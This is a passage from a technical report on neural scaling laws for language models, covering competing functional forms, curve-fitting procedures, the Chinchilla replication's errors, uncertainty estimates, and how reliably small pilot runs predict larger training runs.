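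The Farseer law, proposed along with the 404 runs, has nine numbers to fit and lets both the size of the data penalty and its exponent vary with $N$. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted the Farseer law and Hoffmann's sum to the same 117 models trained on computer code. The average error was 0.82% for the Farseer law and 1.03% for Hoffmann's sum, so both fit well. But the fitted floor was 0.22 for Hoffmann's sum and zero for the Farseer law, and the runs were too small to show which is right.

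Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, wanted a form that also works when text is scarce and the model sees it repeatedly. Hoffmann's sum goes to infinity as data runs out, although a model that has learned nothing can simply guess, with a loss equal to the logarithm of the vocabulary size. The sum also has no way to describe overfitting, where a larger model does worse because it memorises a small dataset. If $U$ is the number of different tokens, $D$ the number processed including repeats, and $L_0$ the loss from guessing, their form is

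$$L = E + (L_0 - E)\,\frac{h}{1+h}, \qquad h = \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}} + \frac{c\,N^{\gamma}}{U^{\delta}}$$

The formula has eight numbers to fit, since $L_0$ is known. The third term of $h$ is the overfitting penalty, which grows with model size. When new text is plentiful and $h$ is small, the formula behaves like Hoffmann's sum.

### Broken and unified laws

All the curves in one variable so far only ever go down, and they get steadily less steep. Some real results do neither. A test score can stay at the level of guessing and then improve suddenly, and in a phenomenon called double descent, larger scale makes a model worse for a while before it improves again. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that joins several power laws end to end:

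$$y = a + b\,x^{-c_0}\,g_1(x)\,g_2(x)\cdots g_n(x), \qquad g_i(x) = \frac{1}{\bigl[1 + (x/d_i)^{1/f_i}\bigr]^{c_i f_i}}$$

Here $y$ can be a loss or a test score, and $n$ is the number of breaks, the places where the slope changes on logarithmic axes. With no breaks, the formula is a power law with a floor and has three parameters. Each break adds a factor $g_i$ with three more: $d_i$ is where the break happens, $c_i$ is how much the slope changes, and $f_i$ is how gradual the change is. The total is therefore $3 + 3n$, or six parameters with one break and nine with two.

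The formula covers one variable at a time. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, extended it to several, including model size, data, training steps and hyperparameters. The building block $K$ is a broken power law in a product of the inputs $x_i$:

$$K = b\prod_i x_i^{-c_{i0}}\,\prod_{j=1}^{n}\left(1 + \left(\frac{\prod_i x_i^{c_{ij}}}{d_j}\right)^{1/|f_j|}\right)^{-f_j}$$

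For a single pass through the text with fixed hyperparameters, the law can take the form

$$L = a_0 + \left(\frac{1}{R} + \frac{1}{a}\right)^{-1}, \qquad R = K_{\text{joint}} + K_N + K_D$$

The block $K_{\text{joint}}$ depends on model size and data together, while $K_N$ and $K_D$ give the loss that remains when one of them is the bottleneck. The number $a_0$ is the floor, and $a$ limits how bad the result can get. With one break in the joint block and none in the others, this form has 13 numbers to fit. The full law adds terms for overfitting and for hyperparameters, so it can describe learning rates that are too high or too low. It can have any number of fitted values, because the researcher chooses how many breaks to include.

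### How researchers choose a form

Published forms vary even more than this. Li and colleagues' survey lists the formula from each paper that reports a scaling law, and most have between two and seven numbers to fit. Laws for mixtures of datasets can have more, because there are extra numbers to fit for each added dataset. Some papers add variables for the vocabulary size, the number of specialised sub-networks in a model, or the share of its parameters that the developer removed.

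According to the survey, researchers choose a form for reasons that include intuition, earlier papers, existing code and the data available. Most of the papers surveyed do not report validating their law in any meaningful way, though the survey does not count how many justify their choice of form. Of the papers that say how many data points they used, most had fewer than 50, which is few for choosing between formulas with five or more numbers to fit.

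Li and colleagues also show that a small change to the curve's form can change the recommended split between parameters and tokens. Some researchers force $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in Hoffmann's sum to be equal, which leaves one fewer number to fit and keeps the best ratio of tokens to parameters constant as compute grows. On two of three datasets, this gave a noticeably different split from the unrestricted fit to the same runs. The survey recommends fitting fewer numbers at a time where possible, because the results are usually more stable.

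When they fitted Kaplan's form, the optimal amount of training data consistently came out as a single data point. They suspect this is partly because the 2020 paper leaves out details. The cause may be simpler, because their survey prints the formula with both fractions upside down. If their code had the same mistake, the formula would treat parameters and data as substitutes, and the best split would always be extreme. An agent that copies a formula from a paper could easily make the same kind of mistake.

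### Whether flexible forms predict better

A form with more fitted parameters nearly always fits the pilot runs at least as well, provided that the fitting program works. The useful test is therefore how well the form predicts larger runs that the researcher kept out of the fit. The table gives results from two of the 2026 comparisons. Videau and colleagues report the mean absolute percentage error, which is the average size of the error as a percentage of the measured loss. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* uses the root mean squared log error, where 0.01 means an error of about 1%.

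| Held-out test | Hoffmann's sum | Newly proposed form | Another flexible form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videau and colleagues' own runs, full grid | 5.17% | 0.70% | 3.98% |
| Same runs, fitted only to the cheap edges of the grid | 14.63% | 1.15% | 4.64% |
| Farseer runs, full grid | 2.46% | 2.31% | 2.43% |
| Loss of the Chinchilla models | 0.017 | 0.004 | 0.010 |
| Error rate on common-sense questions, recurrent models | 0.052 | 0.012 | 0.265 |

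In the first three rows, the new form is the coupling exponent and the other flexible form is the Farseer law. In the last two rows, the new form is the unified law and the other flexible form is its building block $K$ used alone.

The added flexibility of the coupling exponent clearly helped on the first set of runs. It helped most when the pilot runs varied the amount of data only for small models and varied model size only on small amounts of data, a design that took about a fifth of the compute. On the Farseer runs, it barely helped at the largest scales. The first two rows rest on only three held-out runs, with about ten times the compute of the largest run in the grid, so they are weak evidence about forecasts that extrapolate compute by a factor of thousands.

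Adding more fitted numbers did not by itself improve the predictions. The Farseer law has three more than the coupling form and was worse in all three rows. On the full Farseer grid, it predicted runs inside the range of the data less accurately than even Hoffmann's sum, with an error of 1.73% against 0.77%. Its results also varied a lot between repeated fits, so the fitting program probably had trouble finding good values for all nine numbers.

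The last row of the table is a clearer case. With enough breaks, the building block alone can approximate any smooth curve as closely as the full unified law can, yet its error was about five times that of Hoffmann's sum. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* attributes the full law's advantage to its structure, which forces its predictions to be sensible when one input is the bottleneck or performance is near its limit. The full law extrapolated best on 14 of 23 image tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks. Hoffmann's sum and a variant of it for repeated data were never the best.

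The 2022 results for broken laws support the same conclusion. Caballero and colleagues extrapolated the loss of five language models to larger amounts of training data. Adding a floor to a pure power law cut the error by a factor of 10 to 22, to below 0.2%. Adding breaks as well lowered the error slightly further for four of the models and raised it for the fifth. Breaks were more useful for test scores. The broken law extrapolated best on 69% of all image tasks and 75% of all language tasks in the comparison.

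So flexible forms predict better when the extra numbers describe something real, such as a floor or an interaction between $N$ and $D$. The size of the benefit is less certain, because each form won a comparison run by the people who proposed it. Bryant and Liu found their form best in 16 of 18 tests, and the best rival's error was typically 1.5 times as large. A few months later, *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) tested a form derived from theirs on other runs, and its own new form predicted better.

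Some researchers don't use a fixed formula. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found that a neural network or kernel regression (which averages over nearby data points) fits losses better than Hoffmann's sum. But it tested them on randomly chosen runs from the same range, so the result doesn't show that they extrapolate better. The recommended split between model size and data hardly changed, with the best model size growing as $C^{0.48}$ instead of $C^{0.51}$.

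### Whether anyone can see a break coming

A form that allows breaks is useful only if the pilot runs contain some sign of them. Caballero and colleagues tested this by training small models to add four-digit numbers. Performance began to improve much faster once the training set reached about 415 examples. Their formula predicted the rest of the curve accurately only when the fit included runs with at least 720 examples, well past this break. When they simulated the curve without noise, as if they had averaged infinitely many runs, the fit still needed points up to about 415 examples.

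In the formula, a break multiplies the excess loss (the part above the floor) by $(1 + (x/d)^{1/f})^{-cf}$. With $c = 1$, a gradual break ($f = 1$) already lowers the excess loss by 1% when $x$ is a hundredth of $d$, while a sharp break ($f = 0.1$) lowers it by only 0.01% even when $x$ is half of $d$. Seed noise in the excess loss can be around 1%, so no realistic number of pilot runs would reveal the sharp break in advance.

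The unified law has the same limit. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* tested it on a task in which a network receives 40 bits and must learn that the answer depends on only four of them. Training shows no visible progress for the first few hundred steps. The law still extrapolated the results accurately, but a noiseless simulation showed that it does so only when the fitted points come close enough to each break.

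Researchers can choose the number of breaks in the curve by setting aside the few largest pilot runs and keeping the version that predicts them best. This helps with breaks within the range of the pilot runs but gives no information about a sharp break at larger scales. That limitation matters most when forecasting capabilities, where sudden changes are more common than in loss. A sharp break can also make the runs before it useless for predicting what comes after, so a developer who finds one may need several new pilot runs beyond it before extrapolating again.

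## Fitting the curve and stating its uncertainty

Once the pilot runs are finished and the researcher has chosen a formula for the loss, a program fits the formula's constants to the results. The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues introduced, $E + A/N^{\alpha} + B/D^{\beta}$, has five constants ($E$, $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$). Fitting them takes almost no compute compared with the runs. The error in the published Chinchilla numbers arose at this step, which researchers often treat as routine, and a bad fit can look fine on a plot.

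### The usual procedure

Most later work copies the procedure of Hoffmann and colleagues. The first step is to calculate the residual $z = \log \hat{L} - \log L$ for each run, where $\hat{L}$ is the loss the formula predicts and $L$ is the measured loss. For small errors, $z$ is close to the relative error, so a residual of 0.01 means the prediction is about 1% too high.

The program then turns each residual into a penalty, called the Huber loss:

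$$\text{Huber}_\delta(z) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}z^2 & \text{if } |z| \le \delta \\ \delta\left(|z| - \tfrac{1}{2}\delta\right) & \text{if } |z| > \delta \end{cases}$$

The penalty grows with the square of the error up to a threshold $\delta$, and linearly beyond it. With the usual threshold of 0.001, a run 10% off the curve counts about 200 times as much as a run 0.1% off. If the penalty were squared throughout, it would count 10,000 times as much, and one failed run could shift the whole curve. The combined penalty over all runs is called the fitting loss, which is different from the loss of a language model.

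Next, a local optimizer called L-BFGS searches for the numbers with the lowest fitting loss. It starts from one guess, uses the slope of the fitting loss to compute each step, and stops when it can make almost no further progress. It adjusts the logarithms of $E$, $A$ and $B$, which keeps all three positive.

A local optimizer can get stuck in a local minimum that is not the lowest one, so researchers start it from many guesses. The original grid has five values each for $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\log E$, and six each for $\log A$ and $\log B$, which makes 4,500 starting points. Researchers keep the result with the lowest fitting loss.

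### What each choice can change

Some researchers instead take logarithms of the whole formula and fit a straight line by linear regression. This is exact only if the formula is a pure power law or its floor is known. Li and colleagues advise against it in general, because it exaggerates the effect of errors at small values.

The Huber threshold of 0.001 is strict enough that many ordinary runs count as mild outliers, since seed noise alone can be 0.3% of the loss. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that their low-compute runs had larger residuals, which gave the high-compute runs more influence on the fit. They thought this explained why the fit gave smaller optimal model sizes than their other two methods did, but the replication described below found a different cause.

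*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) sets the threshold at 0.1, so nearly every run is penalized by its squared error, and removes about 4% of the data as outliers. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) tried thresholds from 0.01 down to 0.000001 and kept 0.001 because it gave the best R². Li and colleagues compared four types of penalty. Changing the penalty affected the fitted laws less than most other changes to the fitting did, but the recommended amounts of training data still varied widely.

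The fitted curve can depend on where the optimizer starts. When Li and colleagues refitted the Chinchilla runs starting only from the published values, the optimizer ended almost where it began, even though starting from the full grid of points gave a lower fitting loss. An agent that starts from published values to save time may therefore appear to confirm them without having tested them.

*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains why optimizers stop too soon on this problem. A small change in $\alpha$ can cancel a large change in $A$. If $\alpha$ rises by 0.01 and $A$ rises by 23%, the size penalty of a 1-billion-parameter model stays the same, and that of a 70-billion-parameter model falls by only 4%. The fitting loss is therefore steep in some directions and almost flat in others. In one example with noise-free artificial data, the curvature was about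 350 billion times greater in the steepest direction than in the flattest. The optimizer quickly improves the exponents, but then the remaining slope is so small that it stops before it has settled $A$ and $B$.

Their remedy is variable projection. For any fixed $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the formula is linear in $E$, $A$ and $B$, so ordinary least squares finds those three exactly. The optimizer then searches over only $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and the ratio of curvatures in the same example falls to about 11.

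Czech and colleagues tested several methods on 9,216 noisy, deliberately difficult artificial datasets and recorded the worst error in the exponent for the best model size. It was 296% when the optimizer started from a single random guess, 44% with the standard grid and log parameters, and 34% with variable projection. The worst case matters because a developer normally fits a law once. However, Mlodozeniec and Frei point out that variable projection needs squared errors in the loss itself, so it does not work directly with the usual Huber loss on logarithms. In their informal experience, the Huber loss extrapolates better.

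The largest worst-case error, 716%, came from a shortcut that Meta used for Llama 3. At each compute budget, the researcher fits a parabola to loss against the logarithm of model size, takes its lowest point, and fits a trend through those points. But the true curve is not a parabola, and the pilot runs are often not centred on its lowest point. Czech and colleagues extracted Meta's results from a chart and found that, at Llama 3's full budget, the shortcut gives a token count about 60% higher than a direct fit does. They estimate that this wastes only 6.5% of the compute budget, since the loss changes slowly near the best split between model size and tokens.

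Readers often can't check any of this. Of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, 23 do not describe how the fit was optimized.

### The Chinchilla replication

Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the Chinchilla results from a chart, reading each run's model size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the dot's colour. The colour scale had 256 shades, which limited the accuracy of each loss to about 0.01. They recovered 245 runs and fitted the curve to 240, leaving out five that had very little training text for their model size and unusually high losses.

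They found two faults in the published numbers. One was that the paper rounded $\beta$ to 0.28, while its source files had 0.2849. At 100 billion tokens, the rounded value raises the data penalty by about 13%, which adds 0.04 to the predicted loss.

The other fault was in the fitting program, which averaged the penalties over the runs instead of adding them. The best fit is the same either way, but the optimizer stops when its progress falls below a set threshold. Averaging over hundreds of runs makes the measured progress hundreds of times smaller, so the optimizer stopped early, as one of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors later confirmed. After Besiroglu and colleagues undid the rounding, a plot of the residuals no longer looked obviously wrong, but a statistical test still rejected the old numbers, with a p-value of about $10^{-16}$.

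Early stopping also made the uncertainty look far too small. Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated it by bootstrapping, which means refitting the law to many random samples of the runs and seeing how much the answer varies. In each refit the optimizer barely moved from its starting point, so the answers hardly varied. For the exponent $a$ in $N_{\text{best}} \propto C^{a}$, the published 80% interval was 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted 4,000 samples without stopping the optimizer early and estimated 0.513, with an 80% interval about 50 times as wide as the published one.

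The original numbers imply about 70 training tokens per parameter, and the corrected ones about 20. The lower figure agrees with the other two methods in the Chinchilla paper and with how Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, so the error had little effect on that model. For Chinchilla's compute, the optimal model size is about 40 billion parameters by the original numbers and about 72 billion by the corrected ones, which is close to Chinchilla's actual size. A developer who had followed the original numbers would have wasted roughly a tenth of the compute, according to the corrected law.

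Even the corrected law leaves a lot of uncertainty about larger runs. Besiroglu and colleagues find that at $10^{26}$ FLOP it is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

Dropping five runs also mattered. The table applies three published fits to the pilot and target runs from the first section.

| Fit | Floor, $E$ | $\beta$ | Loss at pilot run | Loss at target run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
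| Original, before rounding | 1.693 | 0.285 | 2.53 | 1.92 |
| Corrected, 240 runs | 1.817 | 0.366 | 2.53 | 1.97 |
| Corrected, all 245 runs | 1.89 | 0.452 | 2.53 | 2.01 |

Putting the five runs back moves the loss forecast by 0.04, nearly as much as the optimizer error did, but leaves the exponent $a$ almost unchanged, at 0.512. The same data can therefore determine the best split fairly well but the loss poorly. An agent should state the uncertainty of the quantity the developer will use.

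### Turning loss errors into compute errors

With the best split at each budget, excess loss falls as $C^{-b}$. To lower it by a fraction $p$, a developer must multiply compute by

$$(1-p)^{-1/b}$$

The exponent $b$ is about 0.155 using the original Chinchilla numbers and 0.178 using the corrected ones. Because $b$ is small, $1/b$ is large, and small changes in loss correspond to large changes in compute.

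| Reduction in excess loss | Compute needed if $b = 0.15$ | Compute needed if $b = 0.178$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.07 times | 1.06 times |
| 5% | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |
| 10% | 2.0 times | 1.8 times |
| 20% | 4.4 times | 3.5 times |
| 50% | 102 times | 49 times |

The effect is even larger for errors given as percentages of the total loss. For the target run, a forecast that is 1% too low in total loss is 13% too low in excess loss, and reaching the forecast loss would take about twice the planned compute. If the forecast is 4% too low, it would take about 50 times the planned compute. Even a loss difference of 0.008, the size of the seed noise measured in small models, corresponds to about a third more compute.

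### Fits that agree on the pilot runs but not on the target

Different sets of fitted constants can match the pilot runs almost equally well, and Mlodozeniec and Frei measured how much forecasts from such near-optimal fits can differ. They used four published sets of runs: 123 from Chinchilla, 133 from Llama 3, 149 on an open text dataset called DCLM, and 81 from an open family of models called Delphi. They fitted Hoffmann's sum to each set in the usual way, from 3,125 starting points. They also calculated the lowest possible fitting loss for each set, and the usual fits had losses 2% to 180% above it.

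A finer grid of starting points usually improved the fit, but on the Llama 3 runs a grid of 32 points gave a better fit than the grid of 3,125. Researchers following the usual procedure can't tell how far their fit is from the best one.

Mlodozeniec and Frei then searched for other fits that matched the pilot runs at least as well as the usual fit. They compared the fits with the highest and lowest forecasts at 300 times the largest pilot run's compute, with 20 tokens per parameter. These two fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach the same loss, depending on the set of runs. The search may have missed more extreme fits, so the true gaps could be wider.

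These factors are less strange than they look because, with an exponent of about 0.15, they correspond to excess losses that differ by a factor of roughly 1.5 to 2.1. Some of the disagreement also comes from poor optimization. When the usual fit has a fitting error far above the minimum, many other fits match or beat it. A better optimizer would remove this part of the disagreement.

Even a curve with only three fitted numbers can leave the extrapolation uncertain, as an artificial example shows. Mlodozeniec and Frei generated ten losses between $10^{17}$ and $10^{21}$ FLOP, added 2% noise, and fitted a power law with a floor. Two fits were both within 1% of the lowest possible fitting loss, but their estimates of the compute needed at 300 times the largest run differed by a factor of 74.6. Mlodozeniec and Frei designed the data to be ambiguous, so the example doesn't show how often such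 large differences occur.

### How branch and bound finds a guaranteed range

Instead of following a slope from one guess to the next, Mlodozeniec and Frei divide the whole space of possible numbers into boxes and rule boxes out. They first rewrite each penalty in the formula as

$$\frac{A}{x^{\alpha}} = K\,r^{s}, \qquad s = \log\frac{x}{x_{\min}}, \qquad r = e^{-\alpha}$$

Here $x$ is the number of parameters or tokens, $x_{\min}$ is its smallest value among the pilot runs, and $K$ is the size of the penalty at $x_{\min}$. Since $s$ is never negative for a pilot run, raising $E$, $K$ or $r$ never lowers the predicted loss. So within a box, the predicted loss for every run is lowest at the corner where $E$, $K$ and $r$ are all lowest, and highest at the opposite corner.

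Suppose a run has a measured loss of 2.40, and the two corners of a box predict 2.55 and 2.80. Every fit in the box must miss that run by at least 6%. Adding up these minimum errors over all the runs gives a lower bound on the fitting loss anywhere in the box. If the bound is worse than the best fit found so far, the program discards the box. Otherwise it cuts the box in two and repeats the test on each half, since smaller boxes give tighter bounds. It stops when no remaining box could improve on the best fit by more than a chosen tolerance.

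A second search finds the prediction range, which runs from the lowest to the highest target result that any near-optimal fit predicts. To find the top of the range, the program always works on the box with the highest possible forecast, which is at one of the box's corners. It discards boxes in which nothing fits the pilot runs well enough and splits those it cannot yet classify. When the box it is working on contains only near-optimal fits, that box's highest forecast is the top of the range. The program finds the bottom in the same way, using the lowest forecasts.

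For the artificial example, computing each end of the range took less than a minute. With five numbers to fit, it is still practical to find a guaranteed near-best fit, but a guaranteed prediction range at a tight tolerance needed more compute than Mlodozeniec and Frei had. They therefore used ordinary local search to find the factors of 14 to 146.

The guarantee applies only to the chosen formula and search limits, and to the measured losses. Mlodozeniec and Frei note that each loss comes from a single run, so another seed could shift the whole range. Badly tuned pilot runs would shift it too.

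Their artificial example also shows that even a wide guaranteed range can miss the true loss if the fitted formula has the wrong form. At 300 times the largest run's compute, the guaranteed range is a loss of 0.120 to 0.239, but the formula that generated the data gives about 0.045, far below that range. The true curve has no floor and becomes less steep at one point. The fitted formula cannot represent that bend, so it reproduces the flattening as an approach to a floor.

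### Bootstrap intervals, held-out runs and prediction ranges

A bootstrap interval shows how much the result depends on which runs were in the fit, and it can easily be too narrow, even with a good optimizer. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) refits its law to 100 random subsets, each containing 90% of the runs, and treats the narrow intervals as evidence of a robust law. The intervals are narrow partly because any two subsets share at least 80% of the full set of runs. A simple average would vary only about a third as much across such subsets as across entirely new sets of runs, and fitted curves should behave similarly. Besiroglu and colleagues avoided this by drawing 240 runs from their 240 with replacement, so that each sample left some runs out and repeated others.

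A correct bootstrap still assumes that the formula is right. *M3* (2026), which describes a model of financial-market data, notes that its own intervals make this assumption and leave out variation between repeated runs. Its 90% interval for $\alpha$ was wide, from 0.281 to 0.485. Yet a law fitted to models of up to 366 million parameters predicted the losses of its 1.27-billion-parameter models with an average error of 0.53%. Errors in the fitted constants can cancel out over a short extrapolation, so a good forecast for a model 3.5 times larger doesn't mean that the exponents are well known.

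Of these checks, only held-out runs can expose a wrong formula. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), Hoffmann's sum had a typical error of about 0.8% on the runs used for fitting and 9–10% on held-out runs with up to 1,024 times the compute (converted from average Huber losses of $0.8 \times 10^{-5}$ and 9.0 to $9.8 \times 10^{-5}$, with a threshold of 0.001). Bryant and Liu held out roughly the tenth of runs that used the most compute in each of five published sets, and the typical error of Hoffmann's sum ranged from 2.2% to 9.8%. They suggest conformal prediction, which sets the width of the stated range from errors on runs left out of the fit.

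A held-out run tests the formula only up to that run's scale, and the target run may be much larger. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends also checking the residuals for a pattern. If the formula's predictions are too high for small models and too low for large ones, the errors are partly systematic and will probably grow as the formula extrapolates further.

A bootstrap keeps one fit per sample and a held-out test usually checks one fit, so both can miss other fits that match the data equally well. A prediction range can reveal those fits, but it treats the measured losses as exact. An agent can do all three checks without training anything new. It should not report only the narrowest result, because each check leaves out errors that another would catch.

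### Practical advice from the Hitchhiker's Guide

Choshen and colleagues tested fitting practices on 485 published models from more than 40 families. For each family, they fitted Hoffmann's sum to the smaller models and predicted the loss of the largest. They used ordinary least squares because they found L-BFGS less stable. Their best typical error was 4%, well below the 18% average error of a baseline that assumed the largest model would do no better than the best smaller one.

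Their main advice is to fit losses from throughout training as well as the final losses. This improved the forecasts considerably, as long as they left out the first 10 billion tokens of each run, when the loss is erratic. For some families, including OPT and Pythia, leaving out those tokens cut the error from over 15% to between 4% and 10%. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* similarly reports that the fit became unstable when it included runs that ended before the loss had levelled off.

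Li and colleagues found the benefit of mid-training losses less reliable, since it depended on other fitting choices. These losses also call for caution when the learning rate decays, because a loss measured halfway through a long run is higher than the final loss of a run half as long. Choshen and colleagues assumed this effect was negligible. An agent that uses mid-training losses should bootstrap whole runs, not single measurements, because losses from the same run share the same seed and hyperparameters.

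They call five models a safe minimum and say that more would make the forecast more robust. Larger pilot runs usually help, but in the Pythia family, adding the 2.8-billion-parameter model sometimes made the forecast worse. Cross-validation, which leaves out parts of the data in turn and predicts them from the rest, failed to identify such models.

When compute allows only one pilot model, Choshen and colleagues suggest borrowing $A$ and $\alpha$ from another family and fitting the other three numbers. For the OLMo family, this predicted a 7-billion-parameter model from the checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model with an error below 1%. For OPT, the error at 175 billion parameters was 37% when extrapolating from 8.7 billion, 25% from 13 billion and 15% from 30 billion. Another option is to start the target run and extrapolate its own loss curve, but a reliable forecast can require up to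 30% of the full run, by which time much of the money has been spent.

Choshen and colleagues also suspect that the formula has more free numbers than it needs. Across model families, $A$ and $\alpha$ rise and fall together, as do $B$ and $\beta$, and three combinations of the five numbers account for 99.5% of their variation. If this pattern reflects how models scale, a formula with fewer free numbers would allow fewer conflicting near-optimal fits. But the fitting itself could produce much of the pattern, because a higher $A$ can offset a higher $\alpha$ with little effect on the fitting loss.

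## From predicted loss to choices and capabilities

Competing methods often differ by less than 1% in loss, so even a forecast of the target run's loss that is accurate to within 1% may not show a developer which method to scale up. Loss also doesn't directly measure how good the finished model will be at mathematics or programming. An agent that tests many changes needs a number to rank them by, and the loss of small runs is the easiest to get.

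### When the small-scale winner loses

Suppose a developer compares two methods, A and B, and $x$ is compute relative to the smallest pilot run:

$$L_A = 1.8 + 1.20\,x^{-0.15} \qquad\text{and}\qquad L_B = 1.8 + 1.26\,x^{-0.16}$$

| Relative compute, $x$ | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss with method A | 3.000 | 2.650 | 2.401 | 2.226 | 2.013 |
| Loss with method B | 3.060 | 2.672 | 2.403 | 2.217 | 2.000 |

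If the largest pilot run is at $x = 100$, method A has the lower loss at every size the developer tries. But B improves slightly faster, and the curves cross at about $x = 130$. At $x = 100{,}000$, B matches A's loss with two-thirds of the compute.

When the floors are equal, the curves cross at

$$x = \left(\frac{a_B}{a_A}\right)^{1/(b_B - b_A)}$$

where $a$ is the coefficient and $b$ the exponent of each method. The difference between the exponents is small, and dividing by it makes the answer very sensitive. If the exponents differed by 0.02 instead of 0.01, the curves would cross at about 11, and if they differed by 0.005, at about 17,000. Seed noise alone can shift a fitted exponent by 0.02, so pilot runs like these could not show where the crossing is, or whether there is one.

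The comparison is even harder when the two curves have different floors. As compute grows, the gap between the curves approaches the gap between their floors, and pilot runs far above a floor provide little evidence of where it is. Lourie and colleagues therefore warn that extrapolating two laws far enough amounts to comparing two unreliable estimates of the floor.

### Pre-norm and post-norm

Lourie and colleagues show this problem in a real design choice. A transformer, the standard type of language model, is a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to its input. Normalization rescales the numbers passing through the stack to keep them in a stable range. The original transformer of 2017 normalized after the addition (post-norm), while most later models normalize the input to each layer (pre-norm). If $F$ is the layer and $x$ its input, the output is

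$$\text{post-norm: } \mathrm{Norm}\bigl(x + F(x)\bigr) \qquad\qquad \text{pre-norm: } x + F\bigl(\mathrm{Norm}(x)\bigr)$$

Researchers took nearly three years to settle on pre-norm. An influential 2019 study found pre-norm better in most settings, but post-norm better for machine translation with plenty of data.

Lourie and colleagues tried to recover the answer from small models. For each design, they fitted a law to models with 4 and 34 million parameters and tested it on models with 134 million. They tried 128 hyperparameter settings at each size for pre-norm. Post-norm is harder to tune, so they tried about 512 settings at the two smaller sizes and 128 at the largest. The whole experiment took about as much compute as four or five training runs of a one-billion-parameter model.

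Pre-norm scaled better over the tested sizes, but predictions for larger models depended on an assumption about the loss floor. If each design had its own floor, the fitted curves crossed and post-norm eventually did better, whereas pre-norm stayed ahead if they shared one. Both fits predicted the results of the 134-million-parameter models about equally well, so those results did not show which fit was better.

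There is good reason to assume a shared floor, since two designs trained on the same text should have the same one if the floor is the unpredictability of the text itself. But the predicted long-run winner then depends mostly on this assumption and little on the data. Post-norm's apparent win could also come from poor tuning of its smallest models, which would make its fitted curve too steep.

Lourie and colleagues chose pre-norm for broader reasons, including that post-norm was harder to tune at every size. Their choice seems sensible, but they already knew the accepted answer, so the case does not show how often such judgement would succeed on an open question.

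### How often small runs rank datasets correctly

*DataDecide*, the comparison of 25 text datasets, measured how often small runs lead to the right choice between two datasets. It used 1,050 models, three for each combination of dataset and model size. The right choice was the dataset whose 1-billion-parameter models had the higher average score on ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

Ranking the datasets by the scores of 150-million-parameter models picked the true winner in about 80% of pairs. It got about 60 of the 300 pairs wrong, compared with 150 for random guessing. Each small run took about 2% of the compute of a large one.

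A ranking at one model size cannot predict whether scaling curves will cross at a larger size. Scaling laws fitted to several sizes could in principle, but none of the eight fitting methods in *DataDecide* gave better decisions than ranking at one size with the same compute. The curves seemed to cross often, but real crossings were hard to tell from noise because the scores of repeated 1-billion-parameter runs had a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points. Errors in fitting the curves probably cancelled out the advantage of using them.

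The 80% figure may be too optimistic for a developer who wants the single best dataset. It includes easy comparisons between very good and very bad datasets, and choosing among the top few is harder. Going from 150 million to 1 billion parameters also increases compute only about 44-fold, and curves are more likely to cross over a larger increase.

### Gains that grow with compute

Developers often express the benefit of a method as a compute multiplier, which is how many times less compute it needs than another method to reach the same result. If the old method's excess loss is $aC^{-b}$, the new one's is $a'C^{-b'}$ and they share a floor, the multiplier is

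$$f(C) = \left(\frac{a}{a'}\right)^{1/b'} C^{\,1 - b/b'}$$

When the exponents are equal, the multiplier is the same at every scale, so a small run is enough to measure it. But if the new method has the larger exponent, the multiplier grows with compute, so a small run underestimates the multiplier at larger scales.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time, grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an excess loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. But a modern transformer and one without four later improvements had almost the same scaling exponent, so the benefit of those improvements hardly depended on scale.

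Extrapolating to 2023 compute levels, they estimate that two changes account for 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. These are the switch from LSTMs to transformers and the correction of the 2020 advice on how to split compute between model size and data. Their largest model had only 29 million parameters, so this is a very long extrapolation. They note that researchers have published little on how to scale LSTMs, and that better tuning could narrow the gap with transformers.

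Most small changes to a transformer seem to keep their value as models grow, which is reassuring for an agent that tests them in small runs. But the agent might discard a rare change that looks modest in those runs and becomes very valuable at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues add that some methods might even hurt small models and help large ones. An agent that keeps only the changes that help small models would miss these methods.

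Gains measured separately may not multiply when the changes are combined. The individual gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured multiply to 21.7 times over the LSTM, but a model with all the changes achieved only 7.9 times. An agent that tests changes one at a time should therefore also test the final combination.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that past methods may work better at large scales because developers were scaling up compute. If so, the pattern partly reflects what researchers were looking for, and agents that search mainly with small runs might find methods that work best at that scale.

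### Two ways to predict a benchmark score

The usual way to predict a benchmark score has two steps. The first is an ordinary scaling law for loss, and the second is an S-shaped curve from loss $L$ to accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{a}{1 + e^{-k(L - L_0)}} + b$$

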